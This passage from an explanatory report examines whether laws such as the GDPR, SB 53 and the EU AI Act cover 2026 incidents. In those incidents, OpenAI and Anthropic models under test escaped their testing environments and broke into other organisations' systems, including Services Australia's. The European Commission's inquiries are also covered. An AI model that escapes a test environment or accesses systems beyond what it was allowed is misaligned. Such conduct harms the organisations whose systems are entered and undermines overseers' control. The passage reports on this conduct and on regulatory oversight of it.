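The deadlines in the table of laws might not have helped. A rule like the GDPR's would probably not have applied, because no personal data was involved. SB 53 covers mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so this break-in probably fell outside it. Services Australia wasn't OpenAI's customer, so no contract set a time limit or named a contact.

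### The European Commission's inquiries

The EU is considering whether its AI Act covers break-ins by models being tested. In October 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents the companies had disclosed that summer, in which their models had entered other organisations' systems. It asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

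No formal investigation had begun by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. A breach of the Act's rules for these models could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

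Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the main legal question is whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. Bloomberg's sources argue that they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is easier to defend when a test stays inside the laboratory than when a model breaks into another company's servers.

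Even if the Commission's view prevails, the Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the authorities but doesn't give the organisation whose systems were entered its own right to a prompt warning. An agency like Services Australia could still have to wait for an email telling it about the incident.
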